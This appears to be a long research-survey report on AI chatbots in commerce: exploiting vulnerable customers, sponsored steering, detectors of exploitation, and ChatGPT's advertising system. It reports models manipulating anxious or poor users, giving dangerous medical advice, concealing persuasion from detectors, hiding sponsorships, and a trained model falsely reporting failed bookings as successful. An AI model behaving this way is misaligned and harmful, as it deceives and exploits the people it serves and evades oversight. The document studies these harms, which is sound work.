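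The negative figures for knowledge mean that models exploited a customer's claim to know the subject more often than an admission of ignorance. Flattery may explain this, since someone who says they understand insurance is easy to compliment on not needing a second opinion. The zero for customers with nobody to ask means that models exploited that situation about as much as they exploited the family and friends in the control message. They did so most often by offering to be someone the customer could rely on.

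The models mostly told anxious customers that the operator's option would bring relief. They told customers short of money that a cost was really a saving or an investment. Some replies would be dangerous to follow. One Gemini model told an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home instead of going to the emergency room. Another told a waiter who was short of money to stop a ten-day course of antibiotics on day four, because the remaining pills were "mostly just an expensive precaution".

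Greater ability does not inevitably lead to targeting. GPT-5.4-mini pushed the operator's option in 31.3% of replies, but it was 6.7 points less likely to exploit customers who were short of money. When asked to sell a $120 seat selection to someone who could barely afford the trip, it advised against paying. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Gemini model in the study, was 19.4 points more likely to exploit customers who were anxious and 21.6 points more likely to exploit those who were short of money.

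No real customers read these replies, so the results measure how models behave, not how many people they persuade. Each conversation was a single question and answer. Two language models labelled the replies and agreed less about exploitation (0.60, where 1 is perfect) than about whether a reply pushed the option at all (0.85). Human annotators had similar trouble agreeing about exploitation, though the labels they agreed on usually matched those the two models agreed on.

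### Detecting exploitation from the conversation

An outside auditor, such as a consumer-protection body that receives a complaint, can read the conversation but not the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained small language models to recognise exploitation from the conversation alone. On an equal mix of exploitative replies and ordinary sales talk, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, their best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models with no special training were right at most 62% of the time.

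The detectors were trained on replies from open-source models but did equally well on replies from GPT and Gemini models. They did worse on weaknesses that were missing from their training data. When the researchers trained a detector on three of the customer's four situations and tested it on the fourth, the chance that it would score a random exploitative reply above a random ordinary one fell to 73%. A detector trained on the same amount of text covering all four reached 84%. This matters because people confide far more than four kinds of trouble, and the models used a different tactic for each of the four.

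Detecting exploitation also does not show who is responsible for it, since models sometimes push an option without any instruction. Another set of detectors was used to identify whether a push came from an operator's goal. They scored 95% on the same kind of measure for open models with the plain goal sentence, but only 61% when the system prompt told the model to conceal the goal, and 53% for closed models that concealed it. Two human annotators did little better, correctly classifying 56% and 66% of concealed cases. Exploitation itself remained as easy to detect as before.

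Adding concealed examples to the training data raised the detector's score from 53% to 84%. But an operator can choose a style of concealment that the auditor has not seen. When the chatbot was instructed to give only plain facts, a detector trained on undisguised pushes scored 48%, slightly worse than guessing. The phone company's sales reply, in which every sentence was true, is close to that style.

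Even a good detector raises many false alarms when exploitation is uncommon. In a larger sample in which 9.1% of replies were exploitative, one of the best detectors found about two thirds of the exploitative replies, but roughly a third of the replies it flagged were not exploitative. The share of false alarms would be higher on a website where exploitation was rarer. The detectors also missed more cases among the people they were meant to protect. For open models, they missed 28.6% of exploitative replies to customers who were short of money, compared with 10.4% for other customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sympathetic and exploitative replies use many of the same words.

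### Manipulation that nobody ordered

Sometimes personal information changes a model's advice without any instruction from the operator. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) tested 13 AI agents that chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for users whose emails and personal details they could read. Given identical requests, eight systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users. This is not always against the user's interests, since a rich traveller may well prefer a better seat, but some agents did it even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. Blocking financial details largely removed the difference, while blocking other details could make it up to 40% larger for insurance.

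Training can also teach a model to treat susceptible people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers train a model on users' approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that initially behaved well in almost all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained it towards replies that won approval and away from those that did not.

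In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the group from hints in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or depended on the therapist. The result also held when the background did not describe them as gullible.

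This outcome can arise without anyone intending it. A model scores highest when it encourages the 2% and advises the other 98% well, because treating everyone the same way loses the approval of one group. Paid raters create less of this problem because the model usually has no information about who will rate a reply, so it cannot adapt to that person.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In a booking task, however, the model had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and with the filter it instead learned the subtler tactic of talking users out of booking at all. The harmful models often scored the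 same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, since a model that misbehaves with one user in 50 can look normal on average.

The researchers simulated the users and chose what those users would reward. The experiments therefore show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in products. The closest public case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version praised users and agreed with them so much that many found it absurd. OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

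OpenAI said afterwards that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its automated tests and a small user trial had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company's pre-release checks included no specific test for flattery. There is no evidence that the update singled out susceptible users. It flattered people so widely that they noticed within days, whereas flattery aimed at one user in 50 might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

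The harm flattery does depends on what people want from the conversation. HKU Business School's *AI Sycophancy* describes experiments in which people who received validation from AI became less willing to apologise or repair a damaged relationship, and more convinced that they had been right. But Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that AI advice on average moved 1,500 participants away from their initial leanings across 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered participants and offered more considerations on their side, but the information in its advice generally outweighed the flattery. Making the model more flattering reduced this shift.

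Schwardmann's participants did not prefer more flattering advice, so competition for users need not make chatbots more flattering. Relying on approval clicks still might, because only some users choose to click, and their clicks reflect how a reply felt before they acted on it.

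## Steering purchases in conversation

A chatbot can influence what people buy even if they tell it nothing more personal than which novels they like. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose one title from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book free. Without telling them, the researchers had software randomly select a fifth of the titles each person saw and promote them as if a sponsor had paid.

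### Five ways to promote a book

Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot, which searched the catalogue and displayed a row of five books with the sponsored one first. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The chatbot had four versions. The first placed the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. The second was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The third had the same instructions, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw labels on the sponsored books. The fourth was told to persuade people subtly and hide that it was doing so.

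| Result | Search page | Chat, placement only | Chat, persuasion | Persuasion with labels and warning | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4% | 26.8% | 61.2% | 55.5% | 40.7% |
| Reported any bias | 11.7% | 10.7% | 22.3% | 39.9% | 14.6% |
| Detection score | 2.9% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 35.1% | 9.5% |
| Kept the book instead of taking $1 | 33.1% | 30.3% | 37.6% | 38.7% | 38.2% |

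Participants who reported bias also named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of those books that were sponsored, with a zero for everyone who reported no bias.

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The rate on the search page was not reliably higher than that, and the rate with the chatbot that only placed books was not reliably higher than on the search page. Conversation made a clear difference only when the chatbot was told to persuade. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the rate with persuasion was nearly three times the rate on the search page, but that is a weak standard because the top positions on that page hardly influenced anyone. The two chatbots are a better comparison because they differed only in their instructions, and their rates were 34.4 percentage points apart.

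Of 100 shoppers who use the chatbot that only places books, about 27 would choose a sponsored one. If the chatbot were instructed to persuade, 61 would, so the instructions would change the choices of at least 34 people. About 22 of the 100 shoppers using the persuading chatbot would report any bias. Even if all 22 were among those 34, the other 12 would have been persuaded without noticing any bias. The true number is probably higher, since some of those who noticed must have chosen a different book.

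If the chatbot conceals its persuasion, about 41 of the 100 choose a sponsored book, 14 more than with placement alone. About 15 report bias, compared with 11 when the chatbot isn't selling anything, so some people evidently suspect any shop. On the search page, people who reported bias did little better than chance at identifying the sponsored books. With open persuasion, they were correct about 80% of the time, so most people who missed the promotion had never suspected any. The open version sold much more than the concealed one, and over three quarters of its users noticed nothing, so a shop interested only in sales would have little reason to conceal its persuasion.

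The effect of labels is uncertain. Salvi and colleagues tested unlabelled persuasion in January 2026 and the labelled and concealed versions two weeks later, in a separate study. They recruited both groups in the same way but did not randomly assign people to see labels or not, so some of the difference could come from the people or the date. The estimated reduction of 5.7 points also has a wide range, from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Labels and a warning may help somewhat, but they clearly left most of the effect in place. Even with both, 60% of participants reported no bias, perhaps because some did not consider an announced promotion to be bias.

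### Faint praise for the other books

The models praised the sponsored books, as one would expect. They also made the other books sound dull. Salvi and colleagues had three language models label eleven tactics in the conversations, and counted a tactic only if all three agreed that it was there. They then compared how often each tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and of the others. These are the differences for the chatbot that persuaded openly:

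| Tactic | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | 96 more for sponsored books |
| Linking the book to the reader's stated tastes | 65 more for sponsored books |
| Praise for its reputation that nobody could check in the catalogue | 43 more for sponsored books |
| Popularity as a reason to read it | 33 more for sponsored books |
| Claims that the catalogue showed to be false | 3 more for sponsored books |
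| Caveats and warnings | 55 more for other books |
| Flat, minimal descriptions | 42 more for other books |

A typical caveat in the researchers' coding guide is "it has its moments, but it's not for everyone". Their example of a flat description is "A collection of cosmic horror short stories", which is accurate but gives no reason to read the book. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

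Caveats about the other books had the strongest association with readers choosing the sponsored one. Readers were 20.9 points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the model gave caveats about every other book but not the sponsored one than when it treated them all alike. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 points for links to the reader's tastes. Superlatives had no clear association with choices, but the models used them for the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, so there were few conversations without them for comparison.

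These figures do not show that the caveats caused the choices. The chatbot's instructions were assigned at random, but the model selected its tactics after seeing what the reader wanted. Suppose a reader asks for a short, funny novel, and only the sponsored book is both short and funny. An honest assistant would mention that the other four are long or gloomy, but the reader would probably choose the sponsored one even without those caveats. The caveats and the choice would both result from how well the books fit the request. To measure the effect of the tactics themselves, researchers would have to assign them at random, for instance by giving some readers a dull description of a book and others a lively one.

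The results from the concealed version are consistent with these tactics influencing choices. When the models had to hide their intent, they linked books to the reader's tastes about half as much, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. Differences in tactics statistically account for 11.8 of the 20.5 points by which concealment reduced sales, but this calculation too assumes that the tactics cause the choices.

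If faint praise works, it will be hard to police. None of the eight manipulative cues that Google DeepMind's researchers counted covers it, and a fact-checker would have nothing to correct. People also find it hard to recognise, as the two researchers who tested the coding guide agreed less about flat descriptions than about any other tactic.

### What it means that people kept the book

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the five groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had truly convinced participants, reasoning that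 people who had merely given in would have taken the money.

This is good evidence against one kind of harm, that the chatbot left large numbers of people with books they considered worthless. Participants who received the sales talk were also about as confident as the others that their book suited them, and about as likely to expect to read it within a month.

The choice between keeping a book and taking a dollar could detect a loss from persuasion only if participants valued the book at less than a dollar. If a chatbot talked a reader out of a book she would have valued at $6 and into one she valued at $3, she would keep the second book despite losing $3 in value. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of participants preferred the dollar, which suggests that many of them did not much want any of the books. The comparison is also imprecise, since the share who kept their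 book could have been anywhere from 4.7 percentage points lower to 13.8 points higher with persuasion than on the search page.

Random sponsorship also makes harm less likely. The chatbot's five books were the closest matches to the reader's request, and the sponsored one was picked at random, so it was on average as suitable as the rest. Real sponsors choose what to promote, and a company might pay because its product is new and good, or because it is overpriced and wouldn't sell otherwise. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which tests shopping assistants on simulated customers, also distinguishes between which product people select and how much they benefit from it.

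If participants kept sponsored books as often as other books, about 23 of every 100 shoppers would keep a sponsored book after open persuasion, compared with 8 after placement alone. Total sales would hardly change, so most of the sponsoring publisher's extra sales would come from other publishers.

The experiment covered a single session with cheap goods that participants did not pay for. Over months, customers might come to trust a shopping assistant more, or they might learn to give its advice less weight. The results also can't be used to rank the models. With open persuasion, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only about 80 people talked to each model, so the differences could be due to chance.

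### Spending, choosing and noticing

In ProMarket, Zac and Gal describe an experiment that comes closer to a real purchase. They gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they did not spend. Some used ordinary search, and others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget.

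People with a chatbot spent more than those without one, and those with the steering chatbot spent over a euro more on average. It asked one customer looking for a black T-shirt, "wouldn't you want to go for something that feels a little more premium?" It told another that spending a bit more "might save you in the long run". Amazon's customers rated the clothes that chatbot users bought no higher, so the ratings give no evidence that the extra money bought better clothes. Ratings are a crude measure of quality, though, since people may give a cheap shirt five stars because it was cheap.

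Even the chatbots that weren't told to steer shoppers raised spending somewhat. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the products they recommend. Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, while chatbots draw attention to well-known brands, which often charge more for the name. The groups averaged only 66 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. These shoppers spent more even though they trusted the chatbots less than ordinary search and found the task harder with them. The book readers, by contrast, rated chatting above searching.

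In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants made a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to a GPT-4 assistant instructed to promote one of them without lying. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product.

This result is close to the 34 points in the book experiment, but the two measure different things. Werner and colleagues compared promoting one product with promoting its rival, so their figure combines the effects of both promotions. If both effects were equally strong, promoting one product rather than giving neutral advice would account for about 18 points.

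In this experiment 61% of participants noticed the steering, far more than in the bookshop, perhaps because it is easier to see that an assistant is promoting one product when there are only two. The steering still affected participants who noticed it. Of these, 67% chose the first product when the assistant promoted it and 37% when it promoted the second. Among those who did not notice, the figures were 76% and 31%. The smaller gap among those who noticed does not prove that awareness protects people, since participants whom the assistant failed to convince may have been more likely to notice the steering.

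Chatbots can also advertise to people who aren't shopping. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024; later published as *Ads That Talk Back*), 179 participants wrote stories, meal plans and cover letters with a chatbot that the researchers had built to look like ChatGPT. The researchers told them that the task was to assess the chatbot's personality. For two thirds of them, the software inferred their interests from the conversation, picked a matching product and had the model work it into its replies. Half of this group also saw a small "Sponsored" link below each reply that contained an advertisement.

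About half of those who had the link said they had not noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it. In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% noticed products or brands, but many did not think of them as advertising. One participant, whose story mentioned Marvel, thought the name was simply relevant. Participants rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements. When Tang and colleagues asked participants directly about advertising in a chatbot's replies, many called it manipulative or intrusive.

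Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, and nobody bought anything. The experiment therefore shows how easily people overlook such advertisements, but not whether the advertisements lead them to buy. The results do not apply to the advertisements OpenAI now sells in ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps those separate from the answers.

### Which flight a model recommends

These experiments all measured what people did after talking to a chatbot that researchers had told to sell. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tested how readily models favour a sponsor when the instruction is mild. They set up 23 models as assistants on a travel website for a customer who wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai. One version of the system prompt read, "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". Each model had to suggest one of two flights with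 similar schedules, a sponsored one costing between $1,200 and $1,500 and another costing between $500 and $699.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two other wordings of the prompt gave similar results.

The models' recommendations varied with the customer's circumstances. On average, they recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of customers with well-paid jobs, such as a neurosurgeon, and to 48.6% of customers such as a fast-food worker or a single parent. A surgeon gets nothing in return for paying several hundred dollars more, even if the extra expense hurts them less. When the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

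Wu and colleagues also set the website's commission at 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price, which had a much less consistent effect than varying the customer's wealth. The models seem to follow the request to favour sponsors unless the cost to the customer becomes too obvious, and do not seem to calculate what the company earns.

In a second test, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight by name. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least sometimes, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. The missing prices came mostly from older or weaker models.

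When a study service sponsored the chatbot and a user asked for help with a maths problem, every model tried to solve it. Grok 4.1 Fast also recommended the service in 47% of its replies, while GPT-5.1 never did. When the sponsors were payday lenders, nearly all the models recommended them to people in financial trouble.

It is debatable whether recommending the sponsored flight is a fault. Developers train models to follow an operator's reasonable instructions, and travel websites have always promoted their partners. But a list with a partner's flight at the top leaves customers to compare the options themselves, whereas a recommendation implies that the assistant has already compared them. A website can usually change this behaviour through its prompt. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when the prompt told them to act only in the customer's best interests. GPT-5.1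 and GPT-5 Mini were exceptions, and often recommended it more than 90% of the time even with that instruction.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of them new. The ten new models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of cases on average. GPT-4o recommended it in 45%, well below the roughly 71% that Maier and colleagues infer from the original results. OpenAI may have updated the model since then. Maier and colleagues also confirmed that the customer's wealth affects GPT-3.5's recommendations far more than the commission does. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80.

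Such percentages depend on which model classifies the replies. When the researchers had three language models classify the same replies, the sponsored rates were 47%, 65% and 71%. The finding that many models favour sponsors at a customer's expense holds under all three classifiers, but the number of models above 50% might change. When customers asked for a neutral comparison table, the sponsored rate fell to about 1%.

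No customers took part in either study, so neither shows how many people would have bought the expensive ticket. A $700 difference is easy to spot on a price-comparison website, and people probably check the price of a flight more carefully than the merits of a free novel. The models in the original study are also about a year old, although the newer models Jiang and colleagues tested varied at least as much in how readily they pushed an operator's option.

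### What buyers could gain

Shopping by conversation has advantages. A customer can describe a need in ordinary words, without knowing the product's name or which filters to click. An assistant can ask what matters most, explain a trade-off between two products and point out a misleading claim. In the book experiment, participants rated their overall experience at about 4.2 out of 5 with either the placement-only chatbot or the openly persuasive one, compared with 3.8 for the search page. The placement-only chatbot steered people no more than search did, so a shop could offer that better experience without trying to persuade customers in the conversation.

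Advertising can also pay for a better assistant for people who would not buy a subscription. But a more capable assistant can make the advertising more valuable, and a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well. Whether users benefit overall depends on how much of the added capability is used to help them rather than advertisers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of this trade-off, notes that OpenAI's annualised revenue from advertising in ChatGPT had reached $1 billion by the end of August 2026.

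The evidence that assistants benefit buyers is weaker than the evidence that they steer purchases. The book readers enjoyed chatting more but were no more confident in their choices, and the Amazon shoppers paid more for clothes with no better ratings. Unsponsored advice can also be arbitrary. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that repeating a request could produce a different product. ChatGPT nevertheless stated a personal preference in 79% of the replies in which it recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for the AI summaries in Google's search results. A customer who is told that the assistant would buy a particular phone has no way of knowing that the same request might have produced a different one.

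Such recommendations seem to influence people outside experiments as well. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) combines the conversations and browsing records of people who agreed to share them, and concludes that assistants can lead users to brands they had shown no earlier interest in. Without random assignment, it is hard to rule out that these users would have found the brands anyway.

A company may not know whether its assistant helps or exploits its customers. Travel websites, for example, commonly judge a message by how many bookings it brings in, but *TourMart* (2026) points out that bookings can rise equally whether the message helps the traveller find a better hotel or pushes a worse one that pays a higher commission.

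## Advertising in chatbots and the promise of independent answers

The chatbots in these experiments promoted products because researchers had told them to. The largest AI companies sell more restrained advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compared the companies' public documents in May 2026 and found that the main services keep advertisements visibly separate from the chatbot's answer. This separation may not last, because in the book experiment persuasion inside the conversation sold far more than placement alone.

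### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. OpenAI's test began in the United States on 9 February. The company later added pilots in eight more countries, from Canada to South Korea, according to updates to its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 21 October the programme covered 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI has also signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill unsold advertising space, The Information reported in *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

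According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements appear on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. More expensive plans have no advertisements, and OpenAI doesn't show them to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18 from how they use the service. People on the Free plan can opt out of advertisements, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation.

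ChatGPT usually shows advertisements in a labelled box below a reply. OpenAI is also testing picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. It does not place advertisements near conversations about sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics, and it accepts no political advertising. Some health and financial companies can now advertise, after four changes to the rules since March, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. A health company that qualifies could advertise beside a chat about recipes but not beside one about a symptom. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, questions whether software can recognise every sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. The sensitive topics OpenAI names also do not include money trouble, which the models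 tested by Jiang and colleagues readily exploited.

Advertisements are common in ChatGPT when people ask about things to buy. The marketing firm SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found advertisements on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*).

By default, OpenAI selects an advertisement using the current conversation, the user's general location and their language. If the user has personalisation switched on, OpenAI can also use past chats, stored memories and the advertisements the user has clicked or hidden. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views, not the conversations.

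Advertisers can, however, bring their own data. Cox (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, reported that they can target particular people by uploading a list of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to users. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI said that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can use it to include people in an ad's audience, and that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours. OpenAI's privacy promise thus limits what advertisers learn about users but does not stop them from using what they already know.

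OpenAI also promises that advertisers have "no ability to shape, rank, or alter ChatGPT's responses". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the company separates advertising from answers. One language model reads the conversation and picks suitable advertisements, an auction chooses among them, and another model writes a neutral introduction to the winner. None of this software is part of the system that writes the answer. An OpenAI representative told Search Engine Land that the answering model receives no indication that an advertisement is present unless the user asks about it.

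The promise does not cover what happens after a user clicks an advertisement. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September and which let a user who has clicked an advertisement talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business. The user has chosen to talk to a seller and presumably knows it, but the labels in the book experiment suggest that knowing may not help much.

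### How the auction chooses

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, describes the process for selecting advertisements as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Each advertiser states the most it will pay for a click or a thousand views, and OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum of $3 to $5 per click. The guide gives no formula, but auctions of this kind normally multiply each bid by a relevance score and show the advertisement with the highest result.

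Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to train for a half-marathon. A department store bids $4 per click and has a relevance score of 0.5, because most of its products have nothing to do with running. A running shop bids $3 per click and has a relevance score of 0.9. These numbers are invented.

| Advertiser | Maximum bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department store | $4.00 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
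| Running shop | $3.00 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The running shop wins despite its lower bid. It pays the minimum needed to match the store's 2.0, about $2.22 per click (2.0 ÷ 0.9). If both had scored 0.9, the store would have won and paid $3 per click.

The second-price rule gives advertisers a reason to bid what a click is worth to them. If the running shop had bid $2.50, it would still have won and paid $2.22, but if it had bid $2, it would have lost a click worth $3 to it.

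Weighting ads by relevance also helps users, because it makes it harder for a rich advertiser to appear in every conversation just by paying more. But a relevant ad can still be bad for the user, such as an ad for a very expensive loan shown to someone who has just asked how to pay the rent.

### What other companies do

Google puts advertisements above and below its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in some countries inside them. It draws these advertisements from campaigns that advertisers already run on its search engine. Its Gemini app had no advertisements in late March 2026, though Search Engine Land noted that Google had not ruled them out. Microsoft places advertisements below the replies of its Copilot chatbot. It selects them using the whole conversation and adds a sentence explaining how the advertisement relates to that conversation.

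Qiu and Mei found no disclosed paid placement in Meta AI's replies, but Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements across its other services. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking might see an advertisement for boots on Instagram a week later. The answer about hiking can be honest, but the user is unlikely to connect the advertisement to the conversation.

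Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of advertising, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on replies and no product placements that the user didn't ask for. The pledge applies to Anthropic's own chatbot. A Claude model did sell books when researchers, acting as the operator, told it to.

### Who sees the advertisements

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed audit of ChatGPT's advertising, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, on 5 August 2026. They set up 91 simulated accounts whose profiles reflected neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. Retailers and companies in the information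 sector placed about 57% of the advertisements. The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised, but this visual separation doesn't prove that the answers were independent.

Accounts with lower-income profiles were more likely to receive advertisements. The odds ratio was 0.98 for every additional $1,000 of median household income, so a profile from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would have about 36% of the odds (0.98 to the power of 50), or between 28% and 47% allowing for rounding in the 0.98. The audit found fewer than three advertisements per hundred conversations, and odds are close to probabilities when events are this rare, so the richer profile would see roughly a third to a half as many advertisements.

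Lurie and colleagues could not determine what caused the income gap. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, OpenAI's system may have predicted more clicks there, or the simulated conversations may have differed in a way that affected the results. They found no significant relationship with race, but warned that their sample was too small to settle the question. The income gap may be wider among real users, because people who can afford a more expensive plan see no advertisements.

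### When the model can see the advertisement

An experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026 tested what happens without OpenAI's kind of separation between advertisements and answers. Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians and asked them to choose a treatment. Some prompts contained only the case, while others had a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before it. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

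The models received no instruction to favour the sponsor, unlike those in the flight and book experiments. The advertisement only had to be in the text they processed. Only 29.9% of a sample of written answers mentioned the advertisement.

Most of the shift was between treatments that were all medically appropriate, and the advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unsupported supplements. A patient might therefore pay more for a branded drug without being medically harmed, though the researchers did not measure costs or prescriptions. The comparison Shryock describes also can't separate the effect of the advertising claims from that of simply mentioning the drug, so a neutral paragraph about the drug might have changed the models' recommendations too.

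This setup is closer to a chatbot searching the web or an AI agent browsing a shop, because the pages they read contain advertising. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites research in which specially written web pages made AI search engines promote an attacker's products. A health website that put sponsors' text into its own chatbot's prompt would be an even closer match. The setup does not resemble advertising in ChatGPT, where the answering model normally cannot see the advertisement and OpenAI's rules keep advertisements away from conversations about personal health.

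### Will advertising corrupt the answers?

Critics of chatbot advertising argue that a company dependent on advertisers will want to please them, and that it can tilt its chatbot's answers without displaying anything that looks like an advertisement. They expect that users will not notice and so will not leave for a more honest competitor.

*Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay from the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, calls the advertiser a second customer and "the one with the real money". That is not yet true of OpenAI, where advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year by the end of August, or about a dollar for each weekly user. OpenAI describes advertising as one source of income beside subscriptions, services for businesses and access to its models. But advertising reached that level in less than 200 days, and OpenAI is working hard to expand it. The Information reported on its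 efforts to attract advertisers in *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

OpenAI is also under pressure to make its advertisements work better. A visit from a ChatGPT advertisement earns shops $0.89, compared with $2.45 for one from a Google search advertisement (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). A ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to match Google's rate of return, but the one advertiser whose costs are known paid $1.72. OpenAI could respond by charging less, by matching advertisements to conversations better or, as critics fear, by letting advertising into the answers.

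That a company could do this unseen is hard to dispute. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u the user's preferences and c the conversation. The first term is the probability that the chatbot recommends the product when someone intervenes for commercial reasons (π), and the second is the probability without an intervention (∅). If a chatbot would normally recommend a hotel chain to 20% of travellers and an intervention raises this to 26%, the influence is 6 percentage points. Each recommendation could look reasonable, and nobody could tell which travellers would otherwise have been recommended a different hotel.

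Researchers have designed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the wording of a reply, but Qiu and Mei know of no deployed service that openly runs one. They are more concerned about influence that doesn't involve naming a product, such as how an answer frames a choice, what it encourages the user to do next, and how it shapes what the user wants over months.

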